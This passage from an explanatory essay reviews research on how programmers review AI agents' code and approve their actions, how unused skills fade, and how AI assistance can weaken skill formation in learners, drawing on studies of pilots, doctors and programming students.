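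Review time per change is easier to collect on a large scale, since code-hosting sites record when someone proposes a change and when someone accepts it. But that interval includes time spent on other things and leaves out any reading the programmer did beforehand. For agents that ask permission to act, researchers can measure the share of requests that people approve too quickly to have read them.

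Acceptance rates are no substitute for any of these, because they don't measure the effort programmers put into checking and editing code. Mozannar and colleagues (2024), whose results Burelli and colleagues summarise, sorted programmers' work with an AI assistant into 12 activities. Verifying suggestions took up 22.4% of their time, and double-checking and editing AI-generated code accounted for up to 34.3% of a session. Tang and colleagues (2024) combined eye tracking with records of what programmers did in their editors, and found that people who knew which code came from an AI performed better but reported a higher workload. So knowing that a machine wrote the code can make people more careful. Both results predate the widespread use of agents, and programmers who typed much of the code themselves may have had more reason to read the rest.

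All these measures record how much people check. To tell whether people check too little, researchers also need to know the fault rate, how much harm a fault does and how likely checking is to catch one. Researchers can set the fault rate in an experiment by planting faults, but field data rarely include any of the three.

### What brain and eye recordings add

Burelli and colleagues looked for physical signs of reduced effort. Sixty computer science students in Bari and Copenhagen each did two 20-minute programming tasks, one with ChatGPT next to the editor and one without it. This crossover design, with the order balanced, let the researchers compare each student's results under the two conditions. One task was to program how a phone chooses a network connection, and the other was to program a simple online shop. The instructions came mostly as diagrams, which made them harder to paste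 into ChatGPT. While the students worked, the researchers recorded their brain activity with electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG) and tracked their eyes.

The main brain measure was the ratio of theta waves to alpha waves, which tends to rise with mental effort. Over the two tasks together, the ratio was lower when students had ChatGPT, but when the researchers analysed the tasks separately, the difference appeared only in the first. In the second task, students with ChatGPT blinked more often than those without it. People tend to blink less while reading something demanding on a screen. The researchers interpret both results as signs that students were less mentally engaged when they had ChatGPT.

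The evidence is fairly weak. Eight other measures, including heart rate variability, skin conductance and how long the eyes rested on one spot, showed no difference between working with and without ChatGPT. The presence of AI and the order of the tasks together explained only about 2% of the variation in the brain ratio. Neither of the two positive results appeared on both tasks. Undergraduates and graduate students responded alike, but that comparison covers a narrow range of experience and could easily have missed a modest difference.

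Students who blinked more in the middle of the task while using ChatGPT tended to write worse code, which is roughly what we would expect if they were reading its output less closely. However, students who blinked more without ChatGPT tended to write better code, which is hard to reconcile with a simple link between blinking and inattention. The analysis also included many comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

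In any case, lower engagement is not evidence of complacency, because someone who has ChatGPT write part of a program has less to work out and would probably show less mental effort even if they checked every line properly. The researchers planted no faults and did not measure how well students checked the AI's code. About 82% of the students used AI daily and 90% said they got useful results from it, so most had some reason to trust it. But they had no competing work, and in the 1993 experiment people monitored well when they had no other tasks. The model was GPT-4o mini, a small one by current standards. The study does suggest that programming with an AI takes a different kind of effort from programming alone, and that blink rates and brain waves are not yet a dependable way to monitor that effort.

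### Who reviews the agents' work

The best field evidence comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that other people can review before they are merged. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), Agarwal, Miller and colleagues tracked agent-written and human-written pull requests in public projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the share for human-written ones, which stayed at about 14%.

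Projects reviewed more of the agents' work as agents became more familiar, which is not what we would expect if familiarity simply led to complacency. The 14% also shows that programmers merged plenty of unreviewed code written by people, some of it presumably too trivial to be worth reviewing.

Other figures from the same study look less reassuring. People merged agent-written pull requests several times faster than human-written ones and discussed them less, even allowing for the number of lines changed. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who started the agent; the comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues point out that whether this is a problem depends on how we classify that developer, and that either choice is defensible. If the developer counts as the author, they are reviewing their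 own work, but if they count as a reviewer of the agent's work, agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code.

They also cite a study by Yu and colleagues that found the opposite trend. As individual reviewers gained experience with agents' pull requests, they approved more of them and commented less. Both findings could be true. If a project starts requiring a human review of every change while each reviewer gradually gives each change less thought, the share of pull requests reviewed will rise as the quality of review falls. But the agents may also have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more and comment less. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how many faults there were to find.

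*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises other studies of pull requests, whose findings are also mixed. Duma and colleagues found that many AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing for the rest. People were often steering the agent rather than independently reviewing its code. But Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 278,790 review conversations, found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that people checked more closely or that the code needed more fixing.

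Rahman and colleagues also asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries how they decide which AI-written pull requests to review. Few treated AI authorship alone as a reason to reject one. They were more willing to review a change that was limited in scope, had a rationale that fitted the project, had been tested beyond the automatic checks, and came from a person who answered questions and would maintain the code. This seems a sensible way to use limited attention, because it directs effort towards changes that a reviewer can assess. But an agent can produce a polished explanation and a set of passing tests with very little effort, so some of the traditional signs of a careful author are now weak evidence of care. The survey answers may also reflect how reviewers would like to work more than how they work when tired or rushed.

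Approving an agent's actions calls for a different calculation from approving its code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, most developers who said they reviewed code carefully also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. That could be complacency, depending on the action. It is sensible to approve a request to list the files in a folder without reading it, because nothing much can go wrong. Approving a command that might delete a database without reading it is a poor risk. Suppose that reading the request takes ten seconds, that a mistake would set the developer back eight hours, and that the developer would recognise a dangerous command 80% of the time. Reading then saves time on average if more than about one such request in 2,300 is harmful.

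## Skill decay: losing an ability through disuse

Tomas could overcome his complacency tomorrow by opening the files he approves. Ines already opens hers, but she has lost the ability to spot a missing ownership check and needs practice to recover it. How much practice she needs depends on how fast such skills fade and how easily they return. Very little of the evidence on either question comes from programmers.

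### How fast unused skills fade

In a typical experiment, people learn a task to a known standard, stop for days or months, and then try it again. In 1998 a team led by Winfred Arthur pooled the results of 53 articles on such gaps in a meta-analysis. They measured loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores spread. Someone who starts in the middle of a group and loses one standard deviation ends up ahead of only about 16% of the group's original scores.

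Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, lists the 1998 results by length of gap and repeats the analysis on studies from the same period, including only skills with a substantial physical component. The table gives the average change, in standard deviations, with the number of results for each average in brackets.

| Time without practice | 1998 meta-analysis | Tatel's repeat (physical skills, accuracy only) |
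|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | +0.02 (3) | included in the next row |
| Up to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| More than a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

In both columns, people who had gone more than six months without practice had lost at least one standard deviation on average. The results for shorter gaps are less consistent. In the 1998 figures, people appear to have lost more skill after ten days than after two months, which forgetting can't explain. Each row draws on different studies with different tasks, so it partly reflects what researchers chose to test after that gap. There are also few results for the long gaps. For gaps of a year or more, Tatel quotes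 the 1998 loss as 1.40, while the table gives 1.27, but with three results the difference hardly matters.

The newest meta-analysis appears to be *Procedural skill retention and decay*, the 2025 review that followed Tatel's dissertation. It treats time as continuous instead of sorting it into bands. Accuracy fell by a further 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. In the dissertation, the fitted line for accuracy was roughly

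*loss = 0.25 + 0.08 × months without practice*

which gives a loss of about half a standard deviation after three months and 1.2 after a year.

This line is a poor guide to how a programmer's skills decline, partly because it describes physical skills. Time without practice explained only about 14% of the variation between accuracy results, so the type of task and the way people learned it probably matter a lot. Nearly half the gaps in practice in the dissertation were shorter than a week. A curve fitted the accuracy results better than a straight line, but Tatel rejected it because it implied that skills sometimes improve with disuse.

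In the same dissertation, accuracy on real-world tasks fell more slowly than on artificial laboratory tasks, by about 0.11 standard deviations a month. Occasional chances to perform the skill also slowed the loss of accuracy, by about 0.06 standard deviations a month. An agent user who still writes a query by hand now and then may therefore lose much less than someone who has stopped.

### Why thinking fades before drilled routine

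The 1998 meta-analysis found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations for mainly cognitive tasks and 0.75 for mainly physical ones. Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) found the same difference within a single job. They trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of completed steps and picturing where the aircraft was.

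Practice seems to protect physical and mental skills differently. In Fitts and Posner's well-known account of learning, people first work out the rules of a task, then apply them with fewer mistakes, and finally perform it almost automatically. A drilled movement can reach this last stage, where it needs little deliberate recall. So can some mental steps, and Macnamara and colleagues give the example of adults who know that 2 + 2 is 4 without counting. But complex tasks still take effort, even for experts, because the right step depends on the situation. People have to remember that a step exists, notice that it is due and decide how to carry it out, and they can fail at any of these.

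This would explain why Ines could lose the habit of adding the ownership check, even though she once did it "without thinking". When she wrote queries herself, fetching a record was her cue to ask whose it was. Now she reviews finished queries, and nothing in them points to the missing condition.

*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis of workplace training, also found more decay in mentally demanding tasks, but only modest decay in complex ones. By Tatel's account of the same research, skill declined by about 0.26 standard deviations on tasks with many distinct steps and by 0.50 on tasks with few steps. This may be because people have to work harder to learn a complex task. Programming is both mentally demanding and complex, so the first finding suggests that programming skills would decay more, and the second suggests they would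 decay less.

### Why relearning is quicker

Some of the oldest evidence on relearning comes from psychologists who experimented on themselves. Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Hill practised daily for five months, then tried typing again 25 years later and 50 years later, when he was over 80. In these early studies, people rarely matched their old level at the first attempt, but they regained it faster than they had first reached it.

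The two traditional theories of forgetting can both explain skill decay. In one, the memory of a skill weakens without use, and in the other, later learning interferes with retrieving it. In either case some of the skill survives, so a person who fails a test of it isn't a beginner again and has less to learn the second time.

The measured decay also depends on which attempt researchers score. Someone who does badly on the first query and well on the fifth may have relearned the skill during the test. An average over all five would understate the decay, while the first score alone would exaggerate how much retraining the person needs. Tatel says that many studies in the field mix retention with relearning.

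Quick relearning helps a programmer who plans to spend a week working without AI, but it helps Ines less because she has no reason to think she needs to relearn anything.

### Doing the job without practising all of it

Most of these experiments involve people who stopped doing a task altogether. Programmers who use AI are more likely to keep doing the job but stop practising one part of it.

The best evidence on partial disuse comes from Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year, so they were not out of practice at flying in general. But only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that tells the pilot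 how to steer) switched off, and none practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

The pilots had kept most of their manual flying skill. With both aids off during the arrival, they strayed from their course in one of 48 chances and from their assigned altitude in five. With the autopilot on, they never strayed from their course and strayed from their altitude once, but the difference was not statistically significant.

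Navigation went much worse. All but one pilot could tune a beacon, and all but one could fly to it, so most still knew how to use the equipment. But seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without making any of the navigation errors the researchers counted.

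The researchers also secretly disabled the system that normally announces instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When one altimeter failed, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked another altimeter and 12 drifted off their altitude. Noticing a problem was easier than diagnosing it and responding. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in training did no better, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

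Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots might keep their navigation skills by following along while the computer navigated. They asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). That fits the idea that passive supervision lets a skill weaken. The evidence is weak because there were only 16 pilots, and poor navigators may have been more easily distracted.

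A larger limitation is that the study tested each pilot in one day of simulator sessions, so nobody knows how well the same pilots would have done earlier in their careers. All 16 reported considerable early training in beacon navigation, which makes decay a reasonable explanation for their errors in it. Decay is a less certain explanation for their trouble with instrument failures, since some pilots may never have been good at handling them.

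Automation can also cause errors unrelated to lost skill. During the aborted landing, pilots who steered by hand missed their target speed in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director on, but in only two of 32 with it off. If lost skill alone were the cause, they should have done worse with less help. A programmer who struggles when half of an AI workflow is switched off might likewise be struggling with the unusual mix of manual and automated work.

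### What might fade in programming

No experiment has shown which programming skills go first, so any mapping from the cockpit is inference.

Programmers probably retain everyday syntax best. An experienced programmer has typed loops and function calls thousands of times, and relearning them is quick because an editor or compiler flags most mistakes immediately. Programmers will forget rarely used commands sooner, but they looked those up before AI too.

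It is less clear whether skill at reading code decays, because programmers who use agents may read more code than ever. But reading a change to approve it is different practice from reading code to modify it. A programmer has to work out what each part of a function does to change it, but can approve it after following only the general outline, much as a pilot can watch a map display without keeping track of the aircraft's position.

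Debugging seems more vulnerable to skill decay. It resembles the instrument failures in Casner's study, where most pilots noticed the problem but many had difficulty resolving it. An agent that runs the tests, reads the error and tries a repair does the part the pilots found hard, and the programmer may see only that a test failed and later passed.

Of a programmer's skills, design is the most like a pilot's ability to keep track of where the aircraft is and what has to happen next. Whether programmers keep practising it depends on how they delegate. A programmer who asks for "invoice downloads" and accepts the agent's plan isn't practising design, but one who writes a detailed specification, including who may see which invoice, still is and may get more practice than before.

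The comparison with pilots may also exaggerate the danger. A pilot has seconds to interpret a faulty instrument, while a programmer can usually stop, search the documentation and try again. Slow recall therefore matters less for programmers, but the extra time doesn't help if they fail to realise that there is anything to look up.

### Doctors before and after AI

The colonoscopy study from Poland has a baseline, which Casner's lacks. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided procedures in the three months before four centres introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards. The drop was six percentage points (95%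 confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the season. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects further objections. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument, and if they hurried, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill. Critics also point out that the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly. That objection seems weaker to me than the others, because a study of this size could easily miss a real fall in the detection of such uncommon growths.

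In the conclusion quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, Budzyń and colleagues described "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour". The word "behaviour" covers looking less carefully as well as being less able to spot abnormalities.

Newer studies have not found the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors improved while they had the tool, and their results after losing it were not significantly different from those before they had it.

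The Norwegian results are reassuring, but they don't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval on the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. An odds ratio of 0.76 would mean their detection rate fell from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as the Polish one.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no decline in their unaided detection. According to an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas even improved. The study team included developers of the AI system, so an independent replication would help. Together, the colonoscopy studies make skill decay from AI plausible, but they don't establish it even for colonoscopy.

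### When fifteen minutes is enough

People can also do worse without AI after using it too briefly for disuse to be the cause. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some solved fraction or reading problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar that could give them the answers, while the rest worked without AI. After 10 to 15 minutes the researchers took the AI away and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

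| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: after AI / without AI | Skipped: after AI / without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants could stay in the AI group by copying answers. They fixed this in the second experiment by giving participants an unaided test at the start. The gap shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

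Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison, so people give up sooner. A quarter of an hour is too short for people to forget how to do fractions. Practice may also explain part of the gap, because participants without AI had just worked through up to a dozen problems themselves, while 61% of the AI group in the second experiment said they had mainly asked for answers. Those people solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarifications. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the less motivated ones may have been more likely to ask for answers.

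This kind of carry-over should fade after some time away from the AI, whereas skill decay should get worse the longer a skill goes unused. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they couldn't tell how long the effect lasts. For this reason, Trattner (2026) recommends a delay before the final test in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a proposal for testing what people retain after using AI to check claims. Trattner also notes that doing worse than people who practised doesn't show that someone has become worse than they were before.

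Carry-over might explain some of the disagreement about colonoscopy. The Polish doctors performed their unaided procedures while their centres were routinely using AI, so a habit of relying on it could have affected them. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the tool by the final phase, so any such habit had more time to wear off. This is speculation, and Okumura's results count somewhat against it, since the doctors in that study also worked both with and without AI and their performance did not decline.

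### What researchers know about experienced programmers

Searches have found no study that tests how well experienced programmers work without AI before and after months or years of using it, though one may exist. There is therefore no known direct measurement of whether long use of AI coding assistants erodes skills that programmers already had. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reaches a similar conclusion and describes the evidence in software engineering as limited to industry usage data and self-reports.

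The longest records track programmers' behaviour rather than their unaided skill. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2026) analysed two years of editor logs from 800 developers and surveyed 62 professionals. Developers who used AI wrote substantially more code and deleted significantly more. They could have been accepting poor suggestions and then removing them, or they could equally have been trying out more ideas because code had become quicker to produce. Neither explanation gives much evidence of how well they could program without the assistant.

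*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) also followed professional engineers over time, but it recorded their own perceptions of their focus, experience and productivity. Such impressions can suggest what to investigate, but they can't replace a test of skill, especially if people have trouble noticing their own decline.

The closest account of experienced professionals losing speed after long use of AI is in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), which describes a hospital team that used an AI tool to plan radiation therapy for cancer. About six months in, one member said, "I've gotten slower without it," and several others agreed. The researchers also asked a couple of treatment planners to make a plan from scratch without AI, and saw the result as a vivid example of deskilling. But this was an informal workshop exercise with no comparable test from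 before the tool arrived, so it cannot show how much skill anyone had lost.

The accountants forgot how to do routine tasks after a decade with an automated system. Programmers could plausibly lose skills in the same way, but most have used agents for a much shorter time. Developers in JetBrains' survey still wrote about a quarter of their code by hand, which may be enough to preserve some skills but not others. That much practice would do little for someone who has only ever worked with an agent and never learned those skills.

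## Skills that are never learned because the AI does the practice

Ines used to know that a query for an invoice needs an ownership check. Suppose she has a junior colleague, Samir, who has written every query of his career with an agent. If he had started by hand, he would probably have forgotten the check at some point, seen one customer's invoice appear in another customer's account, and had to work out why. His agent usually includes the check, so he has never had to debug that mistake. When the agent leaves it out, he fails to notice, just as Ines does, but unlike her he has no old skill to recover.

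Samir's problem is that he isn't acquiring skills. This can happen even if the AI makes no mistakes, and a more reliable agent might make it worse by giving him fewer faults to learn from.

### Why good work can hide poor learning

Learners find out from an error message that they have misunderstood something, and they have to correct the misunderstanding to get the program working. When an AI supplies working code, they neither see the error nor correct the misunderstanding. The program is often better as a result, so a teacher or manager who sees only the program may conclude that the learner is doing well.

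Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, borrows a distinction between offloading and outsourcing from Paul Kirschner, who writes about learning. Offloading means letting a tool take over incidental effort, such as remembering where the brackets go, while outsourcing means letting it take over the work of understanding the program's logic. Cognitive offloading in its usual, broader sense covers both. Experienced programmers can hand over the incidental effort and still work out the logic themselves, but beginners can't yet tell the two apart, so they tend to hand over everything.

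Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, compared students' finished work with what they remembered of it. They gave three short C programming tasks to 55 computer science students, mostly beginners, at the University of New South Wales. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the tasks, and students with an ordinary search engine scored 69%. But the ChatGPT group did worse when both groups answered ten questions about the work from memory, scoring 41% to the search group's 53% straight afterwards and 39% to 52% two days later. Immediately after the session, 48% of the ChatGPT group could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the search group.

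The two groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT users seem to have learned less to begin with. This may be partly because they spent less time on the tasks, about 16 minutes compared with 24 for the other group. The questions covered both general programming concepts and details of the students' own code, and a student who forgets a pasted line may still be able to program. The study didn't ask students to write anything new without help.

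### Learning a new library with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior engineers, although 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years.

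Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. One printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other fetched records and coped with missing ones. Half the participants had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

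The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the hand-coding group 67% (d = 0.738, p = 0.01). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. With an effect of this size, a typical AI user scored higher than only about 23% of the hand-coders. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference was not statistically significant. Four hand-coders ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI completed it.

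The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading, as we would expect if people learn to debug by fixing their own errors. The median hand-coder ran into three errors and the median AI user into one. Of the 12 people who finished both programs without an error, ten had AI. Many errors were typos, but the hand-coders also made more mistakes that come from misunderstanding how Trio starts functions and waits for them, which the quiz tested. This explanation fits the results well but remains a hypothesis, because the researchers didn't control how many errors people ran into and hadn't planned the breakdown by question type.

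### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
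| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| AI delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Progressive AI reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly had the AI check or repair their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly level with the hand-coders. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%, so hardly anyone scored near the overall average of 50%. The people who spent longest on the task learned least, so time spent with an AI does not guarantee learning.

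Anthropic's study doesn't establish that asking for explanations protects programmers' learning, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked questions may have been more curious or better prepared. Anthropic doesn't claim that the patterns of use caused the scores. Four participants delegated everything to the AI, while two others also had it write their code but then questioned it about the result. The two groups worked in nearly the same way and their scores were 47 points apart, but they are too small to support a firm conclusion.

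### How far the criticisms reach

The software engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, mainly disputes the finding about speed. Nine of the AI users retyped the AI's code instead of pasting it, and four did some of each. Goedecke calculates that AI users were 25% faster, excluding those who mostly retyped. This is a good reason not to cite the study as evidence that AI saves no time. It hardly affects the result about learning, because people who retyped the code did about as badly on the quiz as people who pasted it, so retyping apparently isn't useful practice either.

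Goedecke also points out that GPT-4o was already an old model and that nobody in the study used an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect because agents require even less of the user. That seems likely for someone who accepts whatever the agent produces, but it is less clear for someone who writes a careful specification and reviews the result, since the study included neither activity.

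Goedecke objects that people who learn less from each task may still learn more overall if they complete more tasks. Someone who learns 75% as much per task breaks even by doing a third more of them. The people who delegated everything were fast enough to do about 1.3 times as many tasks as the hand-coders, but their quiz scores were only about 0.6 times as high, so they fell well short of breaking even. A modern agent might save much more time, but the argument also assumes that learning adds up from one task to the next. Someone who delegates ten similar tasks may miss the same lesson each time.

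Another critic, in sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read*, objects that a quiz taken minutes after the task shows little about lasting knowledge or practical skill. This is probably the study's most serious limitation. Bergh and Vassar's results suggest that such a gap can last at least two days, but they measured students' recall, not professionals' skill. The same critic notes that the least experienced programmers seemed to work faster with AI without learning less, but that group had only four people, too few to support any conclusion.

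The participants also had little reason to learn Trio, since they received a flat fee and would probably never need the library again. An engineer who expects to maintain the code next month might study it more carefully.

### Repairing a program without the AI that built it

Sankaranarayanan's experiment is closer to a programmer's job. Its 78 participants, students and recent graduates of short coding courses, had 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing university courses. A third worked without AI. Another third had unrestricted use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that was good at coding for its time. The rest had the same model, but the editor blocked its code until they had explained in their own words how it worked. A second AI model graded each explanation and returned weak ones with questions.

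Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and planted a bug in every program. The bug made newly added courses appear to be saved but disappear when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it.

| How people built the program | Score for the program | Minutes spent building | Failed the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 65% | 88 | 31% |
| With unrestricted AI | 92% | 48 | 77% |
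| With AI, explaining its code | 89% | 65 | 39% |

The two AI groups built almost equally good programs, but people with unrestricted AI failed the repair task about twice as often as people who had to explain the code. They also failed far more often than people who coded by hand, even though the hand-coded programs were much less complete.

The benefit of explaining may be smaller than it looks. The editor prompted people to explain how the code handled "state updates" (changes to the data the program keeps track of), and the planted fault was in that part of the program, so they had rehearsed the topic of the test. They had also spent longer on the program than people with unrestricted AI. A fault in another part of the program would have been a fairer test.

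The comparison with hand-coders is also imperfect because they had finished less of the application and probably had less code to search. The repair began as soon as the AI was gone, so some people may have given up early for that reason, as in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, rather than because they had learned too little. Still, the difference between 77% and 31% is large, and these problems probably don't explain all of it.

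Six people with unrestricted AI did manage the repair. While building, they asked the AI for explanations 4.2 times on average, compared with 0.4 times for those who failed. This fits the patterns Shen and Tamkin found and has the same weakness, because people again chose for themselves whether to ask.

### Working on a problem before asking for help

An experiment with logic puzzles suggests that how often people ask an AI for help matters less than the work they do before asking. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 adults used clues to put six objects in order. They first worked alone. For the next 20 minutes, some could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI reveal one object's position. Then everyone worked alone again.

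All three groups improved, but people with cheap help improved least. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.32, compared with 1.66 for people with more expensive help and 1.95 for people with none. The evidence for this difference is weak (p < 0.10 on a one-sided test), perhaps because 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did. At the end, the groups were equally accurate, but the people given cheap help were slower.

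The experiment also shows directly that assisted work can mislead an observer. People who used the AI later did worse alone than their middle-phase results predicted, and everyone else did better than theirs predicted. Once the researchers allowed for initial ability, the number of AI requests did not predict how much a person improved. The share of time spent working before asking did, although the link was modest and the researchers had not assigned people to wait. If the link is causal, a programmer who struggles with a bug for a while before asking for help may lose little of the practice.

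### Years of practice in programming contests

All these experiments lasted a few hours at most. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so the study relies on likely signs of AI use, such as users solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections.

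Some of these users were on the rosters of two elite competitions that ban AI and supervise their finals in person. Among users who were not, those with stronger traces of AI gained less in their contest ratings after ChatGPT's release. Each additional standard deviation in those traces went with a gain about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Yao found no significant shortfall among users on the rosters. Among recent entrants who reached the university competition's finals, a larger shift towards AI-like practice went with higher team scores, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.055).

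Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds filter out people who let AI do their practice and admit those who use it alongside their own effort. This is plausible, but the traces have other possible causes. Someone who practises on problems that are too easy will also solve them at the first attempt and improve slowly. Codeforces doesn't supervise its contests, so the ratings may also reflect some AI help. The study is valuable mainly because it covers years of ordinary practice, and the shortfall it finds is small.

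### When learners with AI do as well or better

In some studies, AI has improved learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, a paper on the National Bureau of Economic Research's conference site, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 210 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a short test immediately afterwards, which they were supposed to take without AI. A week later they were still 0.20 standard deviations ahead, although the evidence was weaker (p < 0.10) and the paper's introduction gives the figure as 0.27.

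Students who had been free to use AI while studying were more likely to cheat by consulting forbidden sources during the test, and Contractor and Reyes attribute about 40% of the immediate gain to this. The remaining gain, about 0.15 standard deviations, is small but still in AI's favour.

The students mostly used AI to explain things. Those who mainly asked for explanations or feedback scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on the test. Those who mainly had it draft text got higher marks for their essays that day, but not for an essay they wrote without AI a week later.

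Beginners have sometimes done well too. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), learners used Codex, an early AI code generator, to write programs but had to modify other programs by hand. On tasks involving arrays (lists of values), they scored 50% on the modifications, versus 29% for learners who never had Codex, though the researchers did not consider the difference statistically significant. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes an introductory course that permitted AI but interviewed students about their code. Students' exam scores were about the same as in two earlier years.

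Stable marks are weaker evidence that students are learning to program if students can earn those marks with AI. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) found no significant change in assignment scores as students took up AI. But students could resubmit their work until it passed the tests, so the scores don't measure what they could have done alone.

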